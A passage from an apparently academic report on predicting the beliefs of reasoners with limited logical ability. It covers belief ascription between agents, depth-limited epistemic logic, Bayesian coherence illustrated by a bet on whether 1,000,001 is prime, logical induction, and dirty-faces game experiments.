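At tick 2, South derives *c* and overwrites *a*, the only fact from which it could have derived *r*. None of its rules can fire after that, so it never finds out that the authority wants a report. North thinks South knows, so it sends no reminder, and South never sends the report.

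North would have done no better by assuming that South believes everything its rules yield from *a*. It would then have ascribed *a*, *b*, *c* and *r* to South at every tick, and been wrong about *r* from the start. Alechina and Logan's two conditions for safe closure seem to hold here, but North still goes wrong because it can't read South's later beliefs and has to project them from tick 0.

If North knows the order in which South makes its inferences, and makes one inference about South per tick in that order, its ascriptions match South's beliefs at every tick. But North has its own work to do, and might have time for an inference about South only every second tick.

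| Tick | South believes | North ascribes, using South's order at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *a* | *a* |
| 1 | *a*, *b* | *a* |
| 2 | *b*, *c* | *a*, *b* |
| 3 | *b*, *c* | *a*, *b* |
| 4 | *b*, *c* | *b*, *c* |

At ticks 2 and 3, North still ascribes *a*, which South has overwritten. From tick 4 on, North is right about everything. The second theorem guarantees that this will happen eventually, but not by when, and North can't tell from its own memory whether it has caught up. If North has to decide at tick 3 whether to warn South about the ring road, it will send a message that South doesn't need. At tick 1, North would even have done better with the wrong order at full speed, because it would have ascribed *b* as well.

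Some agents' beliefs never settle. For example, the program that kept overwriting its newest fact believed *d* only at odd ticks from tick 3 onward, even with three memory slots. Someone who knew its strategy perfectly but ran one tick behind would ascribe *d* only at even ticks, and would be wrong about *d* every time. These ascriptions are merely late, because the program does keep coming to believe *d*, but they don't help someone who needs to know whether it believes *d* at a particular tick.

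### Finding out the strategy, or doing without it

A designer who builds both programs can give each one the other's rule order. Designers also need this information themselves. Rakib (2011), in *Verifying Requirements for Resource-Bounded Agents*, tried to check systems of reasoning agents with standard model checkers, which are programs that explore the states a system can reach. The experiments suggested that even problems of reasonable size would probably be too hard for these programs, because too many next states are possible at each step. Rakib's two remedies were to specify the order in which an agent reasons and to describe some agents only by their outward behaviour over time. North could use a description of the second kind, such as "South files a report within five ticks of asking the authority for a form", without knowing anything about South's rules.

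North could also allow for not knowing the order in which South uses its rules. It could work through all six possible orders of the three rules and ascribe to South only the beliefs that every order produces. That gives *a* at ticks 0 and 1, *b* at tick 2, and *c* from tick 3 onward, all correct whichever order South uses. Because *r* is never among these beliefs, North would send the reminder. But twelve rules have 479,001,600 possible orders, and an agent with limited time can't try them all.

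Asking another agent what it believes may be easier than predicting it. In Nguyen's model, an agent can copy a sentence from another agent only if the other agent has it in memory at that tick, so a successful copy shows that the other agent believes the sentence then. The model combines the question and the answer in one step for simplicity. If they were separate messages, the exchange would take at least two ticks, and South could overwrite the fact before its "yes" reached North. Each agent can also copy only a limited number of times, so North has to save its questions for beliefs it can't predict.

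### Using one's own mind as a model

People rarely know each other's rules of inference. They often predict what someone else believes by asking what they themselves would believe in the same position. If Mary sees dark clouds and hears thunder, an observer expects her to believe that it will rain, because the observer would. Kaplan and Schubert worked out when such predictions are reliable.

In their model, each agent has a belief machine, which stores information and answers questions. Two functions describe it:

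- TELL(*S*, *p*) is the state the machine enters when it is in state *S* and receives the sentence *p*. It may accept *p* or reject it.
- ASK(*S*, *p*) is the machine's answer, "yes" or "no", when someone asks it about *p* in state *S*. It must always answer in a finite time.

An agent believes *p* if its machine returns "yes" when queried about *p*. The machine covers only the inferences that the agent makes automatically. For example, someone who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs also believes that Fido is a dog. If she has to work something out deliberately, she does that reasoning outside the machine and acquires the belief when she enters her result into it.

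To predict another agent, North takes a fresh copy of its own machine, in the starting state *S*₀, and tells it what it knows South believes:

> If South believes *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, and ASK(TELL(*S*₀, *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ), *q*) = yes, then South believes *q*.

This rule assumes that the two machines are functionally identical, so that agents believe different things only because they have learned different things. Kaplan and Schubert consider this accurate for artificial agents built to the same design, and a reasonable first approximation for people. Even then, the rule can produce false ascriptions. They prove that it is sound if the machine meets three conditions:

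1. **Closure.** Telling the machine something it already believes doesn't change what it believes. (This is a different condition from closure under a logic.)
2. **Finite basis.** For any state the machine can get into, there is a finite list of sentences that would give a fresh machine the same beliefs. The fresh machine must accept each sentence on the list without dropping any belief it already has.
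3. **Commutativity.** If the machine can accept a list of sentences without dropping any beliefs, it can also do so in any other order, and it ends up with the same beliefs.

To prove this, we use the finite basis condition, which guarantees that some list *L* would give a fresh machine exactly South's beliefs. South already believes *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, so by the closure condition, telling the machine these after *L* does not change its beliefs. By commutativity, the machine ends up with the same beliefs if it hears *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ first and *L* afterwards. The machine never drops a belief, so if it answers "yes" to *q* after hearing only *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, it still answers "yes" after then hearing *L*. Its beliefs are then exactly South's, so South believes *q*.

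Each condition rules out a different kind of mistake. A machine that breaks the closure condition might believe only what it has been told and what is one rule away from that. If South has been told only *a*, it believes *a* and *b*. North knows this and tells its own machine both. Now *c* is one rule away from something North's machine has been told, so that machine answers "yes" to *c*, which South doesn't believe. Any machine that stops a fixed number of steps from what it has been told is liable to this error, but a machine that applies its rules until they produce nothing new, like the agents in Konolige's deduction model, is not.

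The finite basis condition fails if a machine's history affects its beliefs in a way that no list of sentences can reproduce. For example, a machine might infer a late delivery whenever it hears that the bridge is closed, unless it has ever had to correct itself about the bridge. South, a machine of this kind, heard that the bridge was open and then that it was closed. It now believes that the bridge is closed, but it no longer draws conclusions from reports about the bridge. A fresh machine that hears "the bridge is closed" will always infer a late delivery, so North will wrongly conclude that South expects one.

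Commutativity fails for default reasoning. Suppose a driver's machine is told that it is Monday and concludes that the garage is open, unless it has been told that today is a public holiday. If it is told about the holiday first, it never draws this conclusion, but if it is told about the holiday afterwards, it draws the conclusion and then drops it. Another driver, who knows only that the first one believes it is Monday, will run her own machine and ascribe to him the belief that the garage is open. She will be wrong if he has heard about the holiday. People rely on default assumptions all the time, so this is a serious restriction, and Kaplan and Schubert left default reasoning to a separate paper.

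A fourth condition applies when North doesn't know what South calls something. Suppose North knows that there is a bridge that South believes to be closed, but not which one. North can tell its own machine "bridge X is closed", using a made-up name, and see what follows. This works only if the machine has an unlimited supply of names that it treats as ordinary. It must conclude about any real bridge whatever it concludes about bridge X, given the same information, and it must reject any statements about a real bridge that it rejects about bridge X. If the machine could believe "is closed" only of the Old Bridge, it would reject "bridge X is closed", and North would conclude that nobody could believe any bridge to be closed, although South believes it of the Old Bridge.

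Meeting these conditions doesn't make a machine realistic. Kaplan and Schubert describe one that meets the first three and can revise its beliefs when it is told something that contradicts them. It answers a question by checking whether something it has stored covers each part of the question, and it does not combine stored sentences. If someone told it that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs, it would not answer "yes" when asked whether Fido is a dog.

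The conditions also don't help with the river authority's report, because North's and South's machines are not functionally identical. Their rules are in a different order, so they would give different answers after the same reading. The assumption that people have functionally identical machines is a little more plausible than it sounds, because a machine can learn new rules of inference from what it is told. Two people with identical machines may therefore reason differently because they had different teachers. If North's machine hasn't learned a rule that South's has, it will fail to predict some of South's conclusions, but the ones it does predict will be right as long as the conditions hold.

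Simulation of this kind predates these results. Chalupsky and Shapiro (1996), in *Reasoning about Incomplete Agents*, describe SIMBA, a system that an artificial agent called Cassie uses to reason about the beliefs of others. They wanted Cassie to talk to people in ordinary language, so it had to cope with agents that are far from ideal reasoners. SIMBA uses a nonmonotonic logic, in which new information can defeat an earlier conclusion. This is sensible for someone predicting the driver's beliefs, because she should withdraw the ascription if she learns that he has heard about the holiday.

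### How deeply agents can nest beliefs

North may also need to know what South thinks North believes, for example to guess whether South will send a message. Ordinary logics of knowledge let agents reason about "North knows that South knows that North knows…" to any depth. Arthaud and Rinard remove this idealisation by giving each agent a depth, which may differ between possible worlds. The depth of a sentence is how deeply its "knows" operators are nested, so "it is raining" has depth 0 and "Leo knows that it is raining" has depth 1. They keep Hintikka's definition of knowledge but add that an agent can know *p* only if her depth is at least the depth of *p*.

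The logic also includes sentences about depth, such as "Leo has depth at least 5". Mia may know Leo's depth, have only a rough idea of it, or be unsure of her own. The model by Alechina and colleagues set a single limit for all agents and left open whether agents could reason about each other's limits.

The muddy children puzzle shows why depth is useful. In a group of children, *k* have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows if her own forehead is muddy. The children answer truthfully and at the same time.

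If only Zoe is muddy, she sees no mud on anyone else and says yes in the first round. If Leo and Zoe are muddy, both are silent in the first round. Leo then reasons that if he were clean, Zoe would have seen no mud and said yes, so he must be muddy. Zoe reasons in the same way, and both say yes in the second round. If Mia is muddy as well, she must reason about what Leo would conclude about Zoe. If Mia were clean, Leo and Zoe would say yes in the second round. They don't, so in the third round Mia knows that she is muddy, and the other two know the same about themselves. In general, if *k* children are muddy, ideal reasoners are silent for *k* − 1 rounds, and the muddy children say yes in round *k*.

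In Arthaud and Rinard's logic, hearing an announcement reduces an agent's depth by the depth of the announcement. The father's first statement is only about mud, so it has depth 0. When no child says yes, their silence amounts to an announcement that none of them knows whether she is muddy, which has depth 1. There are *k* − 1 such silences before the muddy children can answer, so a child needs depth *k* − 1. Arthaud and Rinard prove that a child who solves the puzzle must have at least this depth and must know that she has it. They also prove that these conditions are sufficient if she also knows that another child has depth at least *k* − 2, knows that this child knows of another who is deep enough, and so on.

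An agent who isn't deep enough to understand an announcement can't tell whether it has happened. Arthaud and Rinard also tried two simpler versions of the logic, but both had faults. In one, an announcement could make agents forget everything they knew. In the other, a shallow agent could pick up information from what deeper agents had learned from an announcement she couldn't understand.

The puzzle also shows how an agent can come to a false belief by assuming that others are logically omniscient. This time Leo and Zoe are muddy and Mia is clean, but Leo and Zoe are too young to reason about each other, so they stay silent in the second round. Mia, who reasons perfectly and assumes that they do too, concludes that they must have seen mud on her, and in the third round she wrongly says that she is muddy. If she had known how deeply they could reason, she would have learned nothing from their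 silence.

Limiting depth solves only part of the problem of logical omniscience. Within her depth, an agent in this logic still knows every tautology and every consequence of what she knows. The student's exam involves no nested beliefs, so even a student of depth 0 would get full marks if she knew the axioms and the answers followed from them. The limit also doesn't make the modeller's work much easier, because working out whether a sentence of the logic can be true is PSPACE-complete with two or more agents. A depth limit suits agents who fail because they lose track of who knows what, but not agents who fail because they are slow or forgetful.

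### Predicting someone who reasons better

North could follow South's reasoning once it knew the order of the rules. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't follow her opponent's reasoning this way. She can be almost certain that she will lose, but she has no idea which moves will beat her. If she could always predict the grandmaster's moves, she could play them herself and be just as strong. Some writers use the term Vingean agency, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for cases like this, where an agent's success is easier to predict than its actions.

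The beginner can assume that the grandmaster is logically omniscient, but this won't tell her much. She will correctly predict that the grandmaster won't miss a winning move, at least in a game as easy as this one, and she might wrongly predict that the grandmaster can't lose to a computer. She would probably also be right that the grandmaster knows the best move, but the assumption won't give her any move she hasn't found herself, because she can't calculate the consequences she is ascribing. A logically omniscient predictor wouldn't have this problem, because she could work out the best moves from the rules.

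The beginner may not need a separate list of the grandmaster's beliefs. If she thinks the grandmaster sees everything about the position that she sees, she can use her own beliefs instead and work out what would help the grandmaster win. If she notices the grandmaster can checkmate in one move, she should expect that move. Beliefs about what someone else believes are most useful when the other person might be mistaken or uninformed, as South was about the report.

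This shortcut is harder to apply when the better reasoner has a belief that the predictor can repeat but not use. Tom has learned only Newton's physics. He knows that Ines, a physicist, believes time passes at a different rate on a satellite, but he cannot calculate the difference. He wants to predict what she will say a satellite's clock will show after a day in orbit. One suggestion is that he should keep two conflicting sets of beliefs, using what he knows of Ines's beliefs where they directly settle the question and Newton's physics everywhere else.

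It is simpler for Tom to accept what Ines believes and treat Newton's physics as an approximation. He can then use one set of beliefs for both of them, as long as he keeps track of how far he can trust the approximation. He will be right if he predicts she will say that the satellite's clock agrees with one on the ground to the nearest second, but wrong if he predicts she will say they agree exactly, because clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 millionths of a second a day.

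Even this fails when Ines starts covering a whiteboard with symbols that Tom can't read as statements. He can't ascribe the beliefs they express to her, because he has no sentence for them, and he can't adopt them. He may notice that she often writes the letter β, but that is a pattern in her behaviour that his beliefs about clocks wouldn't have led him to expect. He can still predict that a navigation system that uses her figures will show drivers the right street.

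## Agents with degrees of belief

So far, this report has treated agents as either believing a sentence or not. But many predictions depend on how strongly an agent believes something. A gambler who thinks a horse has one chance in three of winning will take odds of 4 to 1 and refuse evens, although she believes neither that it will win nor that it will lose. Bayesians represent such degrees of belief, or credences, by numbers from 0 to 1. They call an agent coherent if its credences obey the laws of probability, and they usually assume that agents are coherent. A coherent agent is certain of every logical truth, though it can be unsure about other things, such as the weather.

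### Coherence as logical omniscience

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, states the laws as three axioms:

- Every logical truth has probability 1.
- No sentence has a negative probability.
- If logic rules out two sentences being true together, the probability that at least one is true is the sum of their probabilities.

A sentence therefore never gets less probability than one that entails it. Suppose *p* entails *q*.

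1. *q* is true exactly when either *p* is true or "*q* and not *p*" is true.
2. Those two can't both be true, so the probability of *q* is the sum of their probabilities.
3. The probability of "*q* and not *p*" is at least 0, so *q* is at least as probable as *p*.

Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, identify this rule and the certainty of logical truths as the two main sources of logical omniscience in orthodox Bayesianism. An agent who gives some sentences probability 1 must also give probability 1 to everything they jointly entail in classical logic. A coherent student who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic is therefore certain of the right answers to all twenty exam questions. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, a perfect Bayesian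 must be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

Credences do help with closure under conjunction. Suppose the author who expects a mistake somewhere in her book is 99 per cent sure of each of its 300 sentences and treats the possible mistakes as independent. She can then coherently be only about 5 per cent sure that all 300 are true. But credences don't help in this way when an agent is certain of the premises, as the student is.

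### A bet on a prime number

Suppose someone offers Nora a ticket for 20p that pays £1 if 1,000,001 is prime. Nora is certain of the axioms of arithmetic but has only a few seconds to decide. She can see that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide the number, because it ends in 1 and its digits add up to 2.

By the prime number theorem, about one in ln *N* of the numbers near *N* is prime. For a million this is 1/13.8, or about 0.072. Only 8 of every 30 consecutive numbers are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and every prime of this size is one of those. Nora therefore multiplies 0.072 by 30/8 and gets 0.27. She thinks the ticket is worth 27p, so she buys it.

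A coherent agent who is certain of the axioms gives the sentence probability 0, because 1,000,001 is 101 × 9901. She would sell such tickets at any price. A modeller who assumes that Nora is coherent will therefore predict that she sells at 20p, but she buys.

At 40p the two models make the same prediction, since both Nora and the coherent agent would rather sell than buy. The earlier criterion for a harmless assumption still applies if the modeller lists offers instead of sentences. Assuming coherence is harmless for Nora if her actual credence and the coherent one are either both above or both below each price on the list. Here that is true for any price above 27p.

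With more time, Nora can divide by more primes. Each one that doesn't divide the number raises her credence that the number is prime by ruling out a way it could be composite.

| Primes Nora has tried | Her credence that 1,000,001 is prime | What she does at 20p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | Sells |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 0.27 | Buys |
| The first 15, up to 47 | 0.52 | Buys |
| All 25 below 100 | 0.60 | Buys |
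| 101 as well | 0 | Sells |

The coherent model correctly predicts Nora's action before she starts dividing, by luck, and again after the 26th division. In between, more thinking moves her further from its prediction. Adding a delay to the model would predict when her degree of belief reaches 0, but not the bets she makes before then. The modeller also has to know what method she is using. If Nora notices that 1,000,001 is 100³ + 1³, and remembers that *a* + *b* always divides *a*³ + *b*³, she finds the factor 101 at once.

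MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, defines a person's credence in an unproved statement by the bets she would accept. MacFie argues that we can't usefully assess the answer to one mathematical question alone, because the best answer is always the truth, so we have to assess a method over a whole set of questions. Nora's method does reasonably well on that test, so her 0.27 isn't simply a wrong answer. If she paid 27p for a ticket on every number near a million that is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, she would roughly break even.

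### Asking for less than coherence

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed leaving a possibility open until the agent knows it is false. On this view, Nora must be certain of a logical truth only if she knows it is one, and must add two probabilities only if she knows the two sentences exclude each other. This allows her credence of 0.27 but also allows 0.9, so it doesn't predict whether she will buy. Hacking did not even require an agent who knows both "p" and "if p, then q" to know "q" (closure under modus ponens), because he thought this would lead "disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge".

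Hacking denied that this excuses people from reasoning. A bookmaker who knows no more logic than Nora might still get her to accept a set of bets that is sure to lose her money. Skipper and Bjerring side with Ellery Eells, who objected that such a bookmaker can't exploit an incoherence that Nora hasn't noticed. Nora would count as rational until she noticed the mistake, however glaring it was.

Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal keeps coherence but limits the language. The modeller includes only the sentences that matter to the agent's current problem and adds sentences of the form "*A* entails *B*", treating these as having no internal structure. The agent can be unsure of them and learn them later. Garber wanted to explain how old evidence can support a new theory. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity accounted for it, yet they took it as strong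 evidence for the theory. Garber's agent can discover what the theory entails, whereas a logically omniscient agent would have known it all along.

Garber's model can represent Nora. She gives 0.73 to "the axioms entail that 1,000,001 is not prime", and when she finds the factor 101 she raises this to 1. But the model still assumes that she recognises every tautology built from the sentences in her language, and this leads to wrong predictions about longer sentences. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, imagine that Moriarty gets an associate to offer Watson a £5 bet that pays £100 if this sentence is true:

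> ((*S* and not *W*) or *S*) and (not (*W* and *S*) and ((*S* and *W*) or *W*))

*S* means it is sunny and *W* means it is windy. The part of the sentence before the middle "and" is true only if it is sunny, and the part after it is true only if it is windy and not sunny, so the sentence is a contradiction. Garber's model predicts that Watson will refuse the bet immediately, because the language contains only two basic sentences. But if he has to answer at once and thinks the sentence has more than a 1 in 20 chance of being true, he will accept.

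### Credences after some reasoning

Skipper and Bjerring take the approach that Bjerring and Skipper had used for plain belief, and describe what an agent can come to think after *n* steps of reasoning. Their replacement for the rule about entailment is:

> If *q* follows from *p* in *n* steps of the agent's reasoning, and her credence in *p* is *x*, then ⟨*n*⟩ (her credence in *q* is at least *x*).

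Similarly, an agent can become certain of any logical truth she can prove in *n* steps. In the model, she spreads her probability over worlds, including impossible worlds, which may contain any set of sentences. When she reasons, she adds sentences to a world that follow from what it already contains, without changing the world's probability. If the worlds that contain "it is raining" have a total probability of 0.7, one step can add "it is raining or snowing" to all of them, which brings her credence in that sentence to at least 0.7.

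If each division counts as one step, Nora has 23 steps left after trying 2, 3 and 5. The model implies that she can become certain that 1,000,001 isn't prime after those 23 steps. It doesn't imply that she will carry on dividing, or that her credence will rise to 0.60 on the way.

The model also gives an odd result once Nora finds the factor, because reasoning only adds sentences to its worlds and so can raise a credence but not lower one. She becomes certain of "1,000,001 is not prime", yet her credence in "1,000,001 is prime" stays at 0.27, because the worlds that contained that sentence still contain it. The model therefore predicts both that she will sell the ticket at 20p, given the first credence, and that she will buy it at that price, given the second. A modeller could repair this by discarding every world that contains both a sentence and its negation, and scaling up the probabilities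 of the rest.

### Fragmented credences

Elga and Rayo allow an agent to have several sets of credences at once. They develop the idea of fragmented minds, which Stalnaker and David Lewis pioneered. In their main illustration, two people try to complete an English word that ends in MT. Both can spell "dreamt" and would agree, if asked, that it ends in MT, but only one of them solves the puzzle. A single list of what each person knows would be the same for both, so it can't predict the difference.

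Elga and Rayo use an access table, which pairs each type of situation with a coherent set of credences. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected value according to the credences for the situation she is in. Suppose Nora once memorised the answer to 101 × 9901 for a quiz. Her table might look like this:

| Situation | Credence that 1,000,001 is prime |
|---|---|
| Someone asks what 101 × 9901 is | 0 |
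| Someone offers her the ticket | 0.27 |

Each row can be coherent and still leave room for ignorance of logic, because its worlds include some where words such as "and" and "or" don't have their usual meanings. The agent has to give these words their usual meanings only in the sentences she is attending to. When Watson attends only to Moriarty's sentence as a whole, he may think it could be true. He then looks at *S* and "not *W*", works out when "*S* and not *W*" is true, and moves on to the next part. He updates every row of his table on each piece of information, and by the end his credence in the whole sentence is 0, so he declines the bet.

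The theory also treats thinking as something Watson can choose to do. Looking at another part of the sentence may be his best option if he expects it to help him avoid a £5 loss. Under standard decision theory, he has no such reason to think, because the theory assumes he already knows the answer. In another of Elga and Rayo's cases, Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds. Moriarty has accidentally left the solution on a note nearby. A coherent Watson would already know the solution, so he would gain nothing by looking at the note.

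Fragmentation therefore lets the modeller predict the agent's bets correctly, but only if she knows which situations belong in the table and the agent's credences in each. If she adds a new row for every surprising choice, the table only records the agent's past choices and doesn't predict new ones.

Critics say that the theory still attributes too much logical ability to agents. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* includes an objection adapted from Bjerring and Tang. Suppose an agent can see that *s*₁ entails *s*₂ and that *s*₂ entails *s*₃, and can answer questions about both entailments in the same situation. Her credences for that situation are coherent, so they must also reflect the entailment from *s*₁ to *s*₃. The theory then predicts that she can also answer whether *s*₁ entails *s*₃, although she may never have combined the two entailments.

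Elga and Rayo could put the two steps in different situations, but their model of reasoning would combine them again. Each piece of logical information updates every row, whatever order the pieces arrive in. The model therefore predicts that a student who reads the lines of a forty-line proof in random order, checking each against the lines it depends on, will end up certain that the premises entail the conclusion. Elga and Rayo call this a toy model and assume perfect memory only for simplicity. A version with forgetting could avoid this prediction, but the modeller would then need to know what the student forgets.

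The theory can require too much of an agent even in a single situation. Elga and Rayo credit Dogramaci with the example of a poker player who assigns probability 4/52 to the next card being an ace, 13/52 to its being a heart, and 1/52 to its being the ace of hearts. If she is attending to "ace" and "heart", their rule requires her to assign 16/52 to "ace or heart". But a player who forgets that she has counted the ace of hearts twice will say 17/52.

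*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* suggests an alternative explanation, that an agent's limits come from how it processes stored information. A machine could take two formulas at a time and report whether one follows from the other by a single use of a rule. It would answer "yes" for *s*₁ and *s*₂, "yes" for *s*₂ and *s*₃, and "no" for *s*₁ and *s*₃, without having separate bodies of information. A modeller of such a program should describe its procedure rather than split its beliefs into fragments.

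### Logical induction

None of these proposals explains where a number such as 0.27 comes from. Garrabrant and colleagues address this with a theory of how credences about logic should develop over time. It has three parts:

- A deductive process proves theorems, a few more each day.
- A market gives every sentence a price from 0 to 1 each day. The prices represent the reasoner's credences, and a share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false.
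- Traders buy and sell shares at those prices. On day *n*, a trader has an amount of computing time that is polynomial in *n* to decide on a strategy.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the deductive process has proved the sentence, she makes 0.50 on each new share. Garrabrant and colleagues say that she exploits the market, because her possible losses are limited but her gains are not. A market is a logical inductor if no trader with limited computing time exploits it.

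"Logical Induction" proves that an algorithm can produce such a market for any deductive process. A trader's orders have to change continuously with the prices, so there are always prices at which she doesn't want to trade. The algorithm combines the traders into one, adding more each day, and sets prices that leave this combined trader with almost nothing to gain.

The first of two kinds of result concerns the limit. The price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying when it was low and selling when it was high. The limiting prices are coherent, with every theorem at 1 and every sentence that the axioms refute at 0.

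The other concerns patterns. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. For any particular input *n*, the process can prove it by running the program, which might take until day 2ⁿ. The market learns to price "the output for *n* is 0, 1 or 2" close to 1 by day *n*. If the price on day *n* were below 0.99 for infinitely many *n*, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect her profit. She would exploit the market, so the price can be that low for only finitely many inputs.

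A logical inductor can therefore be confident in a sentence long before anyone has derived it. The timed models of belief can't represent this, because their agents come to believe a consequence only by inferring it. Logical inductors also learn frequencies. If the traders can't predict the late digits of π, the market learns to assign a probability of about 0.1 to the claim that a particular late digit is a 7.

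### What a limit says about a given day

A modeller who knows that an agent is a logical inductor can't infer that its credences are coherent, or even nearly coherent, on day 40, because a result about the limit doesn't rule out any credences on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner could be coherent in the limit and still give probability 1 both to "the program outputs 0 for input 7" and to "it outputs 1 for input 7" until it computes the answer. Their criterion is stricter than coherence in the limit, but it also allows any credences at all on the first thousand days, because a trader who can buy only a limited number of shares can win only a limited amount by betting against them in that time.

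The result about patterns has the same weakness. For each pattern there is some day *N* after which the price is always above 0.99, but the theorem doesn't give a value for *N*. To predict the price on day 40, the modeller needs a bound showing that *N* is less than 40. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, acknowledge that the available bounds are poor and that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently.

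The limit does support some predictions. Two logical inductors that use the same axioms will eventually agree, to within any chosen margin, on any sentence that the axioms prove or refute. A modeller who has measured how quickly a particular agent settles on sentences of a certain kind may also be able to predict its credence on a given day, but that prediction would be based on the measurements rather than the limit.

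Nora's bet shows how different a logical inductor's early prices can be from its later ones. Suppose that on day *n* the market has to price the claim that a certain *n*-digit number is prime, and that a program can generate these numbers quickly. There are fast primality tests that don't need to find any factors. A trader who ran one could profit from a market that kept pricing such claims at 0.27, so a logical inductor learns to price them close to 0 or 1. Nora's behaviour fits the theory only before the inductor has learned this, when the theory makes no prediction.

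### Whether credences should be coherent and whether they are

Bayesians often defend coherence as a standard that people ought to meet. One argument is that an incoherent agent will accept bets she is sure to lose. For example, a bookmaker who knows that 1,000,001 is 101 × 9901 can sell Nora the ticket and keep her 20p whatever happens. Another argument is that incoherent credences are always less accurate than some coherent alternative, as Nora's 0.27 is certainly less accurate than 0.

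Dogramaci replies that a belief can be accurate without being rational. An example is a belief in Fermat's Last Theorem held by someone who doesn't know of any proof.

Others defend coherence as a requirement on ideally rational people. David Christensen gives the example of Kelly, who is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger. She is also confident that she is near one, but not that she is in danger. This is obviously a failure of rationality. Christensen argues that someone who never failed in this way would, in the limit, be logically omniscient.

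Dogramaci thinks the example supports something weaker. Kelly ought to care whether she is in danger, and the conclusion takes only one simple step. Following Gilbert Harman, Dogramaci argues that we have no duty to work out consequences we have no reason to care about. An ideally rational person therefore doesn't need unlimited memory or speed, just as she doesn't need to count the jelly beans in every jar. Dogramaci's rules combine this with Hacking's idea. Suppose Nora is considering whether 1,000,001 is prime, and her evidence, such as the factor 101, puts her in a position to know that it isn't. She must then become certain that it isn't. Until both conditions are met, these rules don't require her to give "1,000,001 is prime" probability 0.

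Dogramaci's case seems convincing, but a modeller can predict what Nora will do without settling the argument. Even if Christensen is right that Nora ought to refuse the ticket, she will still buy it. Her purchase doesn't refute Christensen, who never claimed that people meet the ideal. People can fall short of weaker standards too. Dogramaci's rules imply that Kelly should conclude that she is in danger, but she will do so only if she puts the two facts together in time. Psychologists have to measure how often people make even simple inferences.

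To predict an agent's beliefs from a standard of rationality, the modeller needs evidence that something makes the agent meet that standard. Suppose a bookmaker uses software that compares the odds on "rain" with the odds on "rain or snow" and corrects them whenever they make "rain" more likely. The modeller can safely predict that the published odds will respect the entailment from "rain" to "rain or snow". But if the software never checks arithmetic, the bookmaker might still offer the wrong odds on an arithmetical claim about 1,000,001.

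## Testing the assumption on people

Researchers have to judge people's beliefs by their behaviour, as in Dennett's intentional stance, because they can't read those beliefs as a list of sentences the way an engineer can read the code of a bookmaker's software. They work out what a logically omniscient person would say or choose, then compare that with what people actually say or choose.

People match the assumption closely on the simplest inferences. Bio and Khemlani (2026), in *Naïve epistemics*, review earlier experiments in which nearly all adults accepted modus ponens, such as "If Olga is a client then she is a student; she is a client; so she is a student." But when the second premise was that she is not a student, people accepted the valid conclusion, that she is not a client, only 74 per cent of the time. They also tend to reject "Olga is a student, so she is a student or a programmer",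 which is valid in any standard logic.

All three arguments are very short, and closure under classical logic treats them alike. The assumption therefore gives some wrong predictions even for a single step of inference, depending on the rule. We can safely predict that someone who believes it is raining, and that she needs a coat when it rains, will conclude that she needs a coat. We can be less sure that someone who sees her neighbour leave without a coat will conclude that the neighbour doesn't think it is raining.

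### Why a wrong answer is hard to interpret

To test longer chains of reasoning, economists use the dirty-faces game, which adapts the muddy children puzzle. In *Behavior and Learning in the "Dirty Faces" Game*, Weber (2001) had people play it for money in groups of two or three. Each player is either X (dirty) or O (clean) and can see everyone's type except her own. The experimenter announces whether there is at least one X. In each round, every player chooses "up", which pays nothing, or "down", which wins money for an X and loses money for an O. The game ends when anyone chooses "down", or after as many rounds as there are players.

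An X who sees no other X can choose "down" immediately, which takes one step of reasoning. An X who sees one other X needs two steps, and an X who sees two needs three. If all the players are logically omniscient, and this is common knowledge, they should never fail in any of these cases.

Weber's groups did not behave as the theory predicts, although individuals came closer. Chan (2007), in *Iterative Rationality in the Dirty Faces Game*, reports that most of Weber's subjects managed one step of reasoning, but far fewer chose correctly when they needed more. Lin (2022), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, reports that around half the subjects couldn't manage two steps, both in Weber's experiment and in a later one by Bayer and Chan.

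These players may have reasoned well but doubted that others did. Suppose Ana sees that Carl is an X, and Carl chooses "up" in the first round. If Carl reasons well, he must have seen an X on Ana, since otherwise he would have known that he was the X. But if Ana suspects that Carl is confused, it makes sense for her to keep choosing "up", even if she has followed the argument.

A number-guessing game shows how much such doubts can matter. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average. The target can't be above 67, so nobody should pick more than that. If nobody does, the target can't be above 45, and so on down to 0. Chan reports that the winning numbers in three newspaper contests of this type were between 13 and 17. A logically omniscient reader who predicted the other entries correctly would therefore not have chosen 0.

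Chan also found a fault in Weber's payoffs. A correct "down" paid the same in every round, so a player who knew that he was an X lost nothing by waiting. Carl might have seen that Ana was not an X, worked out that he was, and still chosen "up" in the first round. Ana could then learn nothing from his choice, so her caution is compatible with perfect reasoning by both. Chan's remedy was to reduce the payoff a little each round, so that players lose money by waiting unnecessarily.

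Bayer and Chan (2009) compared the two payoff schemes in *The Dirty Faces Game Revisited*. When people had to rely on each other's reasoning, they followed the theory more often under the new scheme in three-player games, but not in two-player games.

### Partners that never make mistakes

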